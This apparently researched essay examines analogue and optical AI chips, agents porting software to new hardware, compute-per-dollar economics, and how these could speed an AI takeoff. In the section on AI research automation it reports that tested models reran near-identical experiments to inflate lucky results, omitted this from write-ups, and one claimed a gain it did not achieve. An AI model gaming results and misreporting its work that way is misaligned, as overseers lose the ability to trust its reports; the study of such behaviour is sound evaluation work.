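
Microsoft's analogue optical computer multiplies with light and does the rest of its arithmetic in analogue electronics. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) notes that many unconventional computers waste energy by repeatedly converting signals to digital form and back. Microsoft's machine instead feeds its output straight back in as input until the result stops changing.

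This design suits an equilibrium model, whose answer is a state *s* that satisfies *s* = *F*(*s*, *x*), where *x* is the input and *F* is one pass through the machine. *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data* (2026) reports that a pass takes about 20 nanoseconds and the state typically settled after about nine passes, or roughly 180 nanoseconds. An ordinary transformer would fit the machine much less well because it passes data through a fixed series of different layers. Microsoft also lists research on language models that find a stable state in a similar way.

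Engineers can train the model on a digital twin, a simulation of the machine written in PyTorch, and then load the weights onto the device. So the present machine needs an unusual model, but engineers can still train it with backpropagation. Training on an analogue device itself would be harder, because backpropagation relies on knowing the weights and each layer's response precisely. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) discusses alternatives in which each layer learns only from its own activity, as the brain may do, but none had yet matched backpropagation, even in simulation.

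A partial solution is to keep a model's original weights fixed on the chip and train a small set of extra ones, as *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) does. An analogue cell has a limited number of levels, so the method saves up small changes until they are big enough to store. If the smallest step is 0.01 and each update is 0.001, the cell can't store a single update, but ten saved updates move it by one step.

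Size is a more basic obstacle for the optical computer, and better software can't make up for missing hardware. The current hardware has a 16×16 grid of weights, or 256 in total, while Llama-3-8B has more than 30 million times as many. Analogue memory is further along, although *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) found that earlier work on large models had stopped at 1–3 billion parameters.

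### Testing on a noisy device

To improve code for an unfamiliar chip, an agent needs a working device or an accurate simulator, and correct results to compare with its own. *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer* (2026) describes an agent that had all of these for an unusual digital chip that processes radio signals. The simulator predicted the exact number of clock cycles for all twelve kernels, so the agent needed the real chip only for a final check. Measurement was still useful because two of the 61 facts the agent recorded about the hardware and tools contradicted the manual.

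A simulator for an analogue chip also has to reproduce the chip's errors. Feng and colleagues measured the errors on their real chips and fitted a noise model to them, which matched the measurements far better than generic random noise did. An agent with only a manual could easily design a model for the wrong kind of noise. Some memory cells also change slowly after programming, so a model that passes its tests today may fail them later. IBM's simulator, described in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), accounts for this by showing how a model's accuracy changes over time.

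Noise also makes bugs harder to detect. On a digital chip, a test only has to allow for small rounding errors, so it can be strict enough to catch most mistakes. On the analogue chips, LLaDA's score fell from 70.2% to 62.8% with 256 rounds even though the system was working. If a bug lowered the score by another two points, an agent could easily mistake the drop for more noise.

Suppose each measurement is typically off by 5% and a bug shifts the results by 1%. An agent would need about 225 independent measurements to reduce the uncertainty in the average to a third of the bug's effect. If the error is built into the chip, repeating the same test won't reduce the uncertainty enough, because the error will be the same each time. In that case, the agent has to compare many different outputs or many chips. Digital computing has a well-developed theory of how errors spread through a calculation,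 but *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) lists a similar theory for analogue machines as an open problem.

### Can AI supply the algorithms?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the research group Epoch AI's test of whether current models can invent a training method. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a better method for post-training, the stage that improves a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

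On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed a gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that lucky results would make their methods look better, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. This would be even harder to catch on an analogue chip, where results vary more.

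Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. The models therefore also had trouble implementing a known idea well.

Agents have done much better when they can make many small improvements to a known method. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 after almost nine days on eight H200s, closing 82% of the gap. A record counted only if the average of eight training runs beat the target by a set margin, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But none of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

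Other work from October 2026 suggests the same. In *Athanor* (2026), agents were free to direct their own research on post-training a small model, and succeeded by recombining known methods and one another's models. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent watched a training run and rewrote the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights, during the run. On tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe, it matched or beat the best ready-made one.

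That last result is promising for unusual hardware, which usually lacks tuned recipes too. It could also make Hooker's question easier to answer. Bai and colleagues ask whether a new type of model that trains badly is worse or just needs a different optimizer. If agents can tune every candidate carefully, researchers will be less likely to reject a good idea because it was poorly tuned.

Recombining known methods may also be enough in many cases. Researchers had developed diffusion language models before Feng and colleagues tried one on analogue chips, and equilibrium models date from 2019, years before Microsoft's optical computer. An agent that has read the whole literature could match more existing methods to new hardware than people do. But training directly on analogue hardware still seems to need a better method than anyone has found.

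### Would automated researchers remove the barrier?

The optimistic view is that AI will soon be able to do this research too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He bases this on a study by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker guide to open-ended research on new devices.

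Anthropic described a more limited ability in June when it said, according to The Decoder, that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Adapting a diffusion model to an analogue chip may count as incremental work, but replacing backpropagation probably doesn't. Still, Epoch AI tested only a few models on one task, and models are improving quickly, so a 15% result in October is a poor guide to what they will do in a year or two.

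Even if AI can soon invent the algorithms, someone still has to build the devices. Hooker estimated that a new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that hardware based on new materials has a lead time of 10–20 years. Agents may shorten the design stage. In Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues' *Autonomous agentic design for photonics* (2026), agents designed optical components whose simulated performance matched the state of the art. Engineers would still have to make and test such components before a factory could begin slowly increasing production.

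Automated research could also strengthen the hardware lottery, because agents run their experiments on today's GPUs. Suppose a method would work well on an analogue chip but runs ten times slower than its rivals on a GPU. With the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI allowed, an agent could run only a tenth as many experiments on that method and would probably drop it. Developers could reduce this bias by scoring each method on its estimated speed and energy use on the new chip, but they would need a good simulator of a chip that may not exist yet.

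## Would cheaper switching make compute per dollar jump?

Cheaper switching lowers the break-even advantage, so buyers will adopt chips they would once have passed over. Compute per dollar will jump only if some of those chips are much better than the ones in use and factories can make many of them. In late 2026 the best candidates are roughly 20–50% better on some work, and shortages of memory and other parts limit how fast any chip can spread.

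### A simple model of the decision

In this illustrative model, a buyer has a budget *H* for accelerators and their running costs, and the chips have a useful life of *L* months. Porting software to a new make of chip costs *P*, and the new chips do no useful work for *d* months until the port is finished. The new chip would do *r* times as much work per dollar as the old one if its software were as good, but its actual software reaches only a fraction *e* of that performance.

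Switching therefore multiplies the buyer's useful work by *r* × *e* × (1 − *P*/*H*) × (1 − *d*/*L*). It pays when this product is more than 1, which means:

*r* > 1 / [*e*(1 − *P*/*H*)(1 − *d*/*L*)]

Suppose porting the software by hand costs 0.5% of the budget, takes 12 months of the chip's 48-month life and reaches a relative efficiency of 0.7. The new chip must then be 1.91 times as good per dollar for the switch to break even. If an agent finishes the port in three days and reaches 0.95, the new chip needs to be only 1.06 times as good. The table changes one assumption at a time.

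| Case | Break-even advantage |
|---|---|
| Port by hand | 1.91 |
| Port by hand, but the engineers work for free | 1.90 |
| Port by hand, but in three days | 1.44 |
| Port by hand, but with a relative efficiency of 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Port by an agent, in three days and with an efficiency of 0.95 | 1.06 |

The last row uses optimistic assumptions. Anthropic's published time of three days was for porting part of one model, and nobody has shown that a port that short can reach 95% efficiency. But the result doesn't depend much on the number of days. If the chips sat idle for a month while agents tuned the software, break-even would still be only 1.08.

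Engineers' pay barely matters to a large buyer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. A port that takes 30 engineers nine months and costs about $11 million would add 0.03% to that. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* also reports that compute cost Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

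The same $11 million port would take a larger share of a small buyer's budget. One of AMD's 72-GPU Helios racks costs $5–5.5 million, according to *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026). A company with $21 million, enough for four racks, would spend about half its budget on the port, and the new chip would have to be 4 times as good. Such a company has to wait for somebody else to port the software, unless an agent can do it cheaply.

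The formula understates the loss from delay because it counts every month of a chip's life equally. Performance per dollar has been rising by about 49% a year, so the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling. If the value of that computing falls at the same rate as its price, the first year of a chip's four-year life provides 41% of the total value instead of 25%. The break-even advantage for the port by hand then rises from 1.9 to 2.4.

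However, a buyer who orders early can avoid most of the delay. AMD announced Anthropic's order at least five months before the first gigawatt is due to start. Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described similar planning with OpenAI several quarters ahead of delivery. If the port is ready when the chips arrive, *d* is zero even if the work took a year, and the break-even advantage for a port by hand is 1.44.

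Porting before delivery requires early chips or a good simulator, and the vendor's software may not be ready. Shan and colleagues report that AMD wanted nightly public tests of its MI455X software by July 2026, but that the date slipped to October. Companies that rent chips also have less time to prepare. Someone with a one-year rental gains nothing from a port that takes 12 months, while a three-day port uses less than 1% of the rental.

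A buyer who starts early still has poor efficiency unless the extra time produces better software. Real differences in efficiency can also be much larger than 0.7 against 0.95. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives an hourly cost of $1.50 for AMD's MI355X, 19% less than the $1.86 for Nvidia's GB200. But at one serving speed, a million tokens cost $0.342 on AMD's chip, seven times the $0.049 they cost on Nvidia's.

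The GB200 test used a 72-GPU rack, so some of that difference comes from the hardware and belongs in *r*. No software can remove that part. The rest belongs in *e*. Even a free and instant port would not have made the MI355X worth choosing for that job unless agents had also made its software several times faster.

### Releasing a lead or preventing one

If a rival's chips start level with the market leader's and gain 10% on them every generation, they are 1.77 times as good per dollar after six generations. With a break-even advantage of 1.91, nobody switches. If agents then cut the break-even advantage to 1.06, every buyer gains by switching and gets about 67% more useful work from the same budget. The argument for a jump is that if only software keeps buyers from switching to better chips, those chips could spread as soon as agents remove that barrier.

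If porting had been cheap from the beginning, buyers would have moved to the rival's chips in the first generation and gained 10% at a time. They would have ended up with the same chips, but compute per dollar would have risen smoothly. Cheap porting can therefore cause a jump when a chip's lead has already built up, but it also keeps new leads from building up. After that, compute per dollar would jump only if a new chip arrived with a large advantage.

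The gains from cheaper switching would probably arrive in stages, because a small advantage in compute per dollar will justify switching for the largest laboratories first. Agents have also been improving for more than a year, so the most attractive switches have become worthwhile before the others.

Cheap porting may also change which chips companies build, which could make later jumps in compute per dollar larger. A startup that doesn't need years of software work before its first sale can try a more unusual design, and investors have more reason to fund it. This seems right, but the process is slow. Hooker estimated that a new generation of chips takes two to three years, and the most radical devices need different models as well as different code.

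Buyers can sometimes gain without switching, because a credible threat to leave puts pressure on the seller to lower its price. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, argue that the more TPUs the large laboratories buy, the more they save on GPUs. Google also has room to compete on price. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google about $1.03 an hour and that outside customers pay more.

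A vendor can cut its price in a day, so competition could raise compute per dollar faster than any new chip could. But a vendor that already sells everything it can make has little reason to cut prices. If it did, each laboratory would pay less for its share, but the total amount of computing in the world would stay the same until factories expanded.

### Is a much better chip already waiting?

Epoch AI compares chips by peak performance per dollar. The table shows its figures for the last quarter of 2025 and each chip's share of spending, calculated from the same data.

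| Chip | Peak performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 15% |

Epoch AI's figures may overstate the backlog of cheaper compute that could produce a jump. By those figures, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar and got 3% of the spending. But Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin. Google wasn't selling TPUs to outside buyers at its own cost, and any direct sales at that time were too small to appear in the data. If an outside buyer had to pay twice Google's cost, the TPU's advantage would shrink to 1.26 times. The figures also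 use each chip's peak speed, which software may not reach.

Measured costs give a better idea of what a customer would gain. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* compares the cost of serving the language model Qwen3.5 397B on Google's newer Ironwood chip and on two Nvidia chips. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. Serving the model therefore costs 1.23 times as much on the B200 as on Ironwood, and 1.52 times as much on the B300. At 20 tokens per second per user, the ratios are 1.50 and 1.96.

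These measurements already include the efficiency of the software, so *e* drops out of the formula. A buyer whose software is as efficient needs an advantage of 1.34 to justify a port that takes up 12 months of chip time, and 1.01 if it takes up three days. Ironwood's lead of 1.23 over the B200 lies between these, so quick porting would change the buyer's decision. The lead of 1.50 at the lower speed would have justified even the slow port.

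Ironwood's advantage is probably smaller than this for many buyers. The chip has no circuits for 4-bit numbers, so SemiAnalysis compared both companies' chips using 8-bit numbers. A customer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers could get more out of the Nvidia chips. Ironwood also has to compete with Nvidia's newer Rubin.

The difficulty of switching isn't really holding Ironwood back either. Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, and it was already using TPUs before agents could do much porting. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this was double the previous quarter's computing power. It was probably around a fifth of all the AI computing power sold, if global sales kept to their trend.

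The advantage AMD claims for Helios is also modest, at up to 30% more tokens per dollar (*AAI 2026*, 2026). If a customer matches AMD's result, switching would again be worthwhile with a quick port but not with a year's delay. Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD's Instinct MI455X*, find that the chip's matrix circuits are much faster than its predecessor's only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. A model that needs 16-bit arithmetic throughout would benefit less.

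Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) reports a larger lead for AMD's older chip, with up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar. Much of that lead comes from the prices Signal65 used. In one test, the two systems served the same number of users, and AMD's cost about 40% less per hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that AMD's hourly cost is only 13% lower for very large owners. In another test, AMD's system processed 1.3 times as many financial documents per hour, which is 2.1 times as many per dollar at Signal65's prices but 1.5 times as many at SemiAnalysis' estimates.

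A specialized chip could still have a much larger lead on one kind of work. Epoch AI's data leaves out Cerebras, Groq and Meta's own accelerators, among others. AMD also agreed in 2026 to buy Taalas, which designs chips for fast, efficient inference. But these examples don't show that there is a general-purpose chip that is several times better per dollar and lacks only software. If agents made switching cheaper today, it looks like compute per dollar could rise by tens of percent.

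### How much of a better chip could buyers get?

Suppose a new chip delivered ten times as much compute per dollar as existing chips and received 5% of a year's spending. The other 95% would buy 0.95 times the old total, and the new chip would add 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the year's spending would buy 1.45 times as much compute as before. In general, if *s* is the new chip's share of spending and *A* is the ratio of its compute per dollar to that of existing chips, after all losses from software, the total is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*A* − 1).

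| Share of a year's spending | Chip 1.3 times as good | Chip twice as good | Chip ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.003× | 1.01× | 1.09× |
| 5% | 1.015× | 1.05× | 1.45× |
| 20% | 1.06× | 1.20× | 2.80× |
| 80% | 1.24× | 1.80× | 8.20× |

How much the chip's tenfold advantage raises compute per dollar depends on whether its servers are cheaper or faster. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center. If servers became ten times cheaper but no faster, the total cost would fall by 54%, and a dollar would buy 2.2 times as much computing. For a dollar to buy ten times as much, the new server has to do ten times the work for about the same price and power.

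The share a chip can win depends on manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as the two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor, and advanced packaging is the process that joins them. The processors were not a bottleneck. Memory has also become more expensive, and by May 2026 HBM made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

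A new accelerator that uses HBM needs the same scarce parts as the chips it replaces. AMD's MI455X has 12 HBM stacks and Nvidia's Rubin has 8, each holding 36 gigabytes. At peak 8-bit speed, the MI455X provides about 1,670 trillion operations per second per stack and Rubin provides about 2,190 trillion. If the supply of stacks is the limit, each stack moved from a Rubin to an MI455X provides 24% less peak computing, even if AMD's chip is better value for the customer.

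The comparison isn't entirely fair to AMD, because Nvidia needs stacks that run 40% faster, and fewer stacks are that fast. Extra memory also helps a chip serve large models. But in a shortage, compute per stack can matter more than compute per dollar. A chip that keeps a model's weights in its own circuits could avoid the HBM shortage, though it would need a lot of silicon to hold a large model.

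The shortage has already affected AMD's designs. AMD had planned to attach up to a terabyte of slower, cheaper memory to each MI455X but dropped the plan, and Shan and colleagues think tight supply was the reason. In November 2026, AMD also introduced the MI450X, a version with less memory that keeps the rack's throughput (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*). Selling this version may let AMD make more chips from the same amount of memory.

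### Helios and the difficulty of building racks

A buyer of Helios needs a complete, working rack, and the racks are hard to build. Shan and colleagues describe 1,728 cables that run above the circuit boards from the switch chips to the connectors at the back of the rack. Workers have to fit them into crowded trays, and any cable can fail during assembly. Nvidia had the same trouble with its GB200 and GB300 racks and removed such cables from the trays of its Rubin racks. By the time Nvidia announced the change, it was too late for AMD to adopt it for Helios.

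The connections at the back of the rack have also been unreliable. When technicians start up a rack, they have to tune the hundreds of chips that clean up its signals. AMD depends on Broadcom for the switches, because no other supplier ships one that is fast enough. An agent might help with tuning, but it can't supply a missing switch or repair a connector.

AMD has still kept roughly to its timetable for the first shipments. In late 2025, it promised Helios from the third quarter of 2026. In July, The Straits Times reported that shipping would begin by the end of that quarter (*AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). In November, Su said that the MI455X had started shipping in volume during the quarter (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running. The production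 problems therefore seem more likely to slow the increase in shipments than to delay its start.

AMD's customers plan to install about 3 gigawatts of its hardware in 2027. At 246 kilowatts per rack, that is about 12,000 racks, which would cost $61–67 billion at Mujtaba's prices. Worldwide spending on accelerators was about $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, and at recent growth rates it would reach about $550 billion in 2027. AMD's share would be a little over a tenth, or less after excluding the processors and networking that the rack price also covers. If Helios is 30% better value than Rubin, choosing it for that share would raise total compute bought in 2027 by about 3%.

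### Power and contracts

New chips also need a building with enough electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that companies take about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data center. A better chip released halfway through construction can still be installed if its racks fit the planned power and cooling. Su told analysts that AMD and its customers had already planned the land and power for their 2027 installations. Much of the space would therefore already be taken if a new chip were announced next spring.

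An owner could instead remove old chips to make room. If the new chips did twice as much work per watt, the same building could do twice as much computing. But the owner would have to buy a full set of new chips and lose the income the old ones would still have earned. While computing is scarce, even old chips earn a lot, so replacing them is attractive only if the new chips are much better.

Long purchase commitments, such as those OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have made to AMD, also reduce the share of spending that can move to another platform. Suppliers often will not reserve memory and packaging without such a commitment. So the contracts that let a new platform grow can leave buyers with less money to spend on a better one the following year.

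Meta's order shows how early a buyer may have to decide. According to Shan and colleagues, most of the MI455Xs that Meta ordered are a special version with half the computing silicon and half as many memory stacks, each with 8 layers instead of 12. Meta's recommendation systems team chose this design before the company set up TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models. The lab doesn't want the smaller chip because it is much worse at training and running language models. Even if Claude ported every kernel the lab uses, the chip would still have only a third of the standard version's memory.

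These limits are looser for some buyers than for others. A company can resell or rent out chips it no longer wants, and a laboratory that expected a large gain would pay a high price for early supply. TPU shipments also recently doubled in one quarter, which shows that output can rise quickly when a supplier has arranged for the parts in advance. But no buyer can get millions of an unexpected new chip made within weeks, however much it pays. The fourth premise, that only porting slows the spread of better hardware, is therefore false for chips that laboratories have to buy and install.

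### Would a jump stand out from the trend?

Epoch AI calculates compute per dollar by dividing the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. This ratio grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Given the uncertainty in the data, the true rate is probably between 36% and 66% a year.

Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% in the last quarter of 2025.

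Nvidia's Blackwell is a useful test of how fast a better chip can spread when software is a small obstacle. Customers could stay on CUDA, although they needed new kernels to get the best speed, and Nvidia was already the largest buyer of many of the scarce parts. The switch to Blackwell still took more than a year. A rival that starts with less supply would probably need longer, however good its coding agents are.

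With 5% of spending, the tenfold chip would add about as much as an average year of progress. Combined with the usual 49%, it would bring the year's improvement to about 2.2 times, close to the pace of the Blackwell years, so it would be hard to tell from a chart of compute per dollar that anything unusual had happened. With 20% of spending, the chip would multiply total compute per dollar by 2.8 before any ordinary progress, a clear break from the trend.

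The effect on the total supply of computing would also be easy to overstate. The computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more. At that rate, a 45% increase in purchases equals about five months of growth. Laboratories keep using the chips they bought in earlier years. If growth is steady and nobody retires any chips, one year's purchases make up 60% of the computing power installed by the end of that year, so a 45% increase in those purchases would add 27% to the total.

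Epoch AI's figures use peak speeds, so they leave out gains in attained efficiency. If agents raise the attained efficiency of installed chips from 40% to 60%, each chip does 1.5 times as much useful work. That gain is slightly larger than the one the tenfold chip would bring to a year's purchases, and it applies to the whole fleet without new memory, racks or electricity contracts. In a takeoff, better software on existing chips could therefore raise compute per dollar sooner than a change of hardware. The gain would be largest on chips whose software is still poor, and much smaller on Nvidia fleets that engineers have tuned for years.

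## How much would this speed up an AI takeoff?

Agents that port and tune software would probably speed up a takeoff, but only by a limited amount. They get more work out of each chip but don't increase the number of chips. The quickest gain comes from faster code on the chips laboratories already own, and it runs out as the code approaches the hardware's limit. The effect also depends on how much AI research needs extra compute, which researchers disagree about.

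### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, describes three ways for AI to speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which lead to better models that can find more of them. AI can also design better chips for later models to run on, and it can help make more chips. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delay, because it requires training a new model, while expanding chip production requires building new factories.

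Better software alone might be enough to cause rapid, accelerating progress. Forethought argues that if it isn't, better software and chip designs together still might be.

Porting belongs partly to the software loop and partly to the chip-design loop. An agent can write kernels without waiting for a factory, but the effect is like adding hardware, because the same chips finish more work. Porting is also the last step before a new chip design becomes useful. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, 6 to manufacture and 12 to port software to. Cutting the port to a few days shortens the cycle from 42 months to about 30. If agents also cut the design stage to 6 months, cutting the port would halve the cycle, from 24 months to about 12. So porting matters more as AI shortens the other steps, unless engineers can do it on a simulator while the factory makes the chip.

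Porting adds nothing to chip production.

### Faster code now, better chips later

A laboratory can install a faster kernel on all its chips of one type at once. The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the chips' current efficiency, so a fleet that runs at 40% of its limit can do at most 2.5 times as much work. Each additional 20 points of efficiency also helps less, since going from 40% to 60% multiplies the work by 1.5 but going from 60% to 80% multiplies it by only 1.33. Few real workloads will get close to 100%.

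Sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. If the installed stock of chips grows at the same rate, the largest possible gain from better kernels equals about one year of ordinary growth, and the step from 40% to 60% equals about five months.

The limit applies only to a fixed calculation. A lab can get past it with a lower-precision number format or an algorithm that needs fewer operations, but that is algorithmic research and risks making the model worse.

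Making new chips easier to adopt has a slower effect, because buyers gain only as the chips arrive, but it can help again with every generation. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the past year's chips provide 60% of it. If poor software then holds those chips to 70% of the speed they will eventually reach, the fleet loses 18% of its potential work. Having good software ready on the day of delivery would prevent that loss every year.

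Free switching between chips could give buyers a fixed advantage or one that grows with each chip generation. If it always gives them a chip 10% better than the one they would otherwise have used, they are 10% ahead in the first generation and still 10% ahead in the fifth. If competition instead makes every chipmaker improve by an extra 10% per generation, buyers are 61% ahead after five. Easier porting could increase competition that much, but five generations take years, and a fast takeoff could be over by then.

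### Would scarce compute stop a takeoff driven by software?

AI researchers need ideas and chips to test them on. If AI supplied almost unlimited ideas, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might soon have far more than it could test. However, better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this disagreement into a model. Algorithms improve at the rate

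θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of today's algorithms and θ is a constant. F is the research effort that a laboratory gets from research compute K and labor L, which can come from people or AI. The exponent φ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for the duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel.

The result depends mainly on σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. If σ is above 1, more AI labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and progress can explode if φ + λ is also above 1. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found this possible, though the evidence was mixed.

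If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort however much labor there is. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI's help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites two studies that also estimate that this condition fails, one by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI and one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The dispute is therefore mostly about σ.

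Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. On its face, this gives a σ of about 2.6, which means they could easily substitute compute for labor. But their largest models also grew, so an experiment near that size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. Counting those experiments instead of raw compute gives a σ of about −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

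The data is too limited to show which version is right. It has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The data also ends before AI did much of the research, so the estimates describe human labor.

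### What another doubling would change

The table shows how research effort changes in this kind of model if AI multiplies research labor by ten and a laboratory then doubles its research compute. Labor and compute have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1. The table also adds a middle case where σ is 1.

| Can labor replace compute? | Effort with 10× labor | Effort with 10× labor and 2× compute | Gain from doubling compute |
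|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 17% |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100% |

Extra compute is therefore worth most if the skeptics are right. But in that case every further speedup also needs more compute, and better kernels can give a fleet running at 40% efficiency only 2.5 times as much. Progress would speed up by at most that factor and then depend on the supply of chips again.

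If labor can easily replace compute, the software loop may keep accelerating without extra chips. Faster kernels would then make each advance arrive slightly sooner. With 17% more research effort, work that would have taken 12 months would take a little over 10.

Laboratories might also spend the extra compute in a way that doesn't help research. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of large experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest models. If faster kernels double both, a laboratory can train a larger model but can't run more experiments at that model's scale. To run more experiments, it would have to limit the size of its models.

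*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI's efficiency, which is how much research it can do with the same compute, and its capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Faster kernels directly improve only efficiency. In the paper's model, research tasks depend on one another, so running more copies of an AI helps less and less while people still have to do some of the work. However, the model doesn't account for possible compute shortages in experiments or training runs, where faster kernels would probably help most.

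Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labor or compute. They calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up the search for algorithms by 0.8%. That loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If existing algorithms also help researchers find new ones directly, with a strength of 0.3, the two strengths add up to 0.7. Acceleration sustains itself only if the total is above 1.

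Kernel-writing agents add another loop, in which more capable AI writes faster kernels, which leave more compute for research. If this loop's strength were 0.1, the total in this example would rise to 0.8. But the loop would weaken as the code approached the hardware limit, because even a much better agent would find little left to improve. It could therefore push a total that was already near 1 above 1 only temporarily.

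Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI had not reached this point as of September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9%, although it has risen recently. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

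### What METR found at Anthropic

Evidence from inside an AI lab came two months later. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It compared Anthropic's recent progress with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work.

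| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9×, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5–2.8× |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4× |

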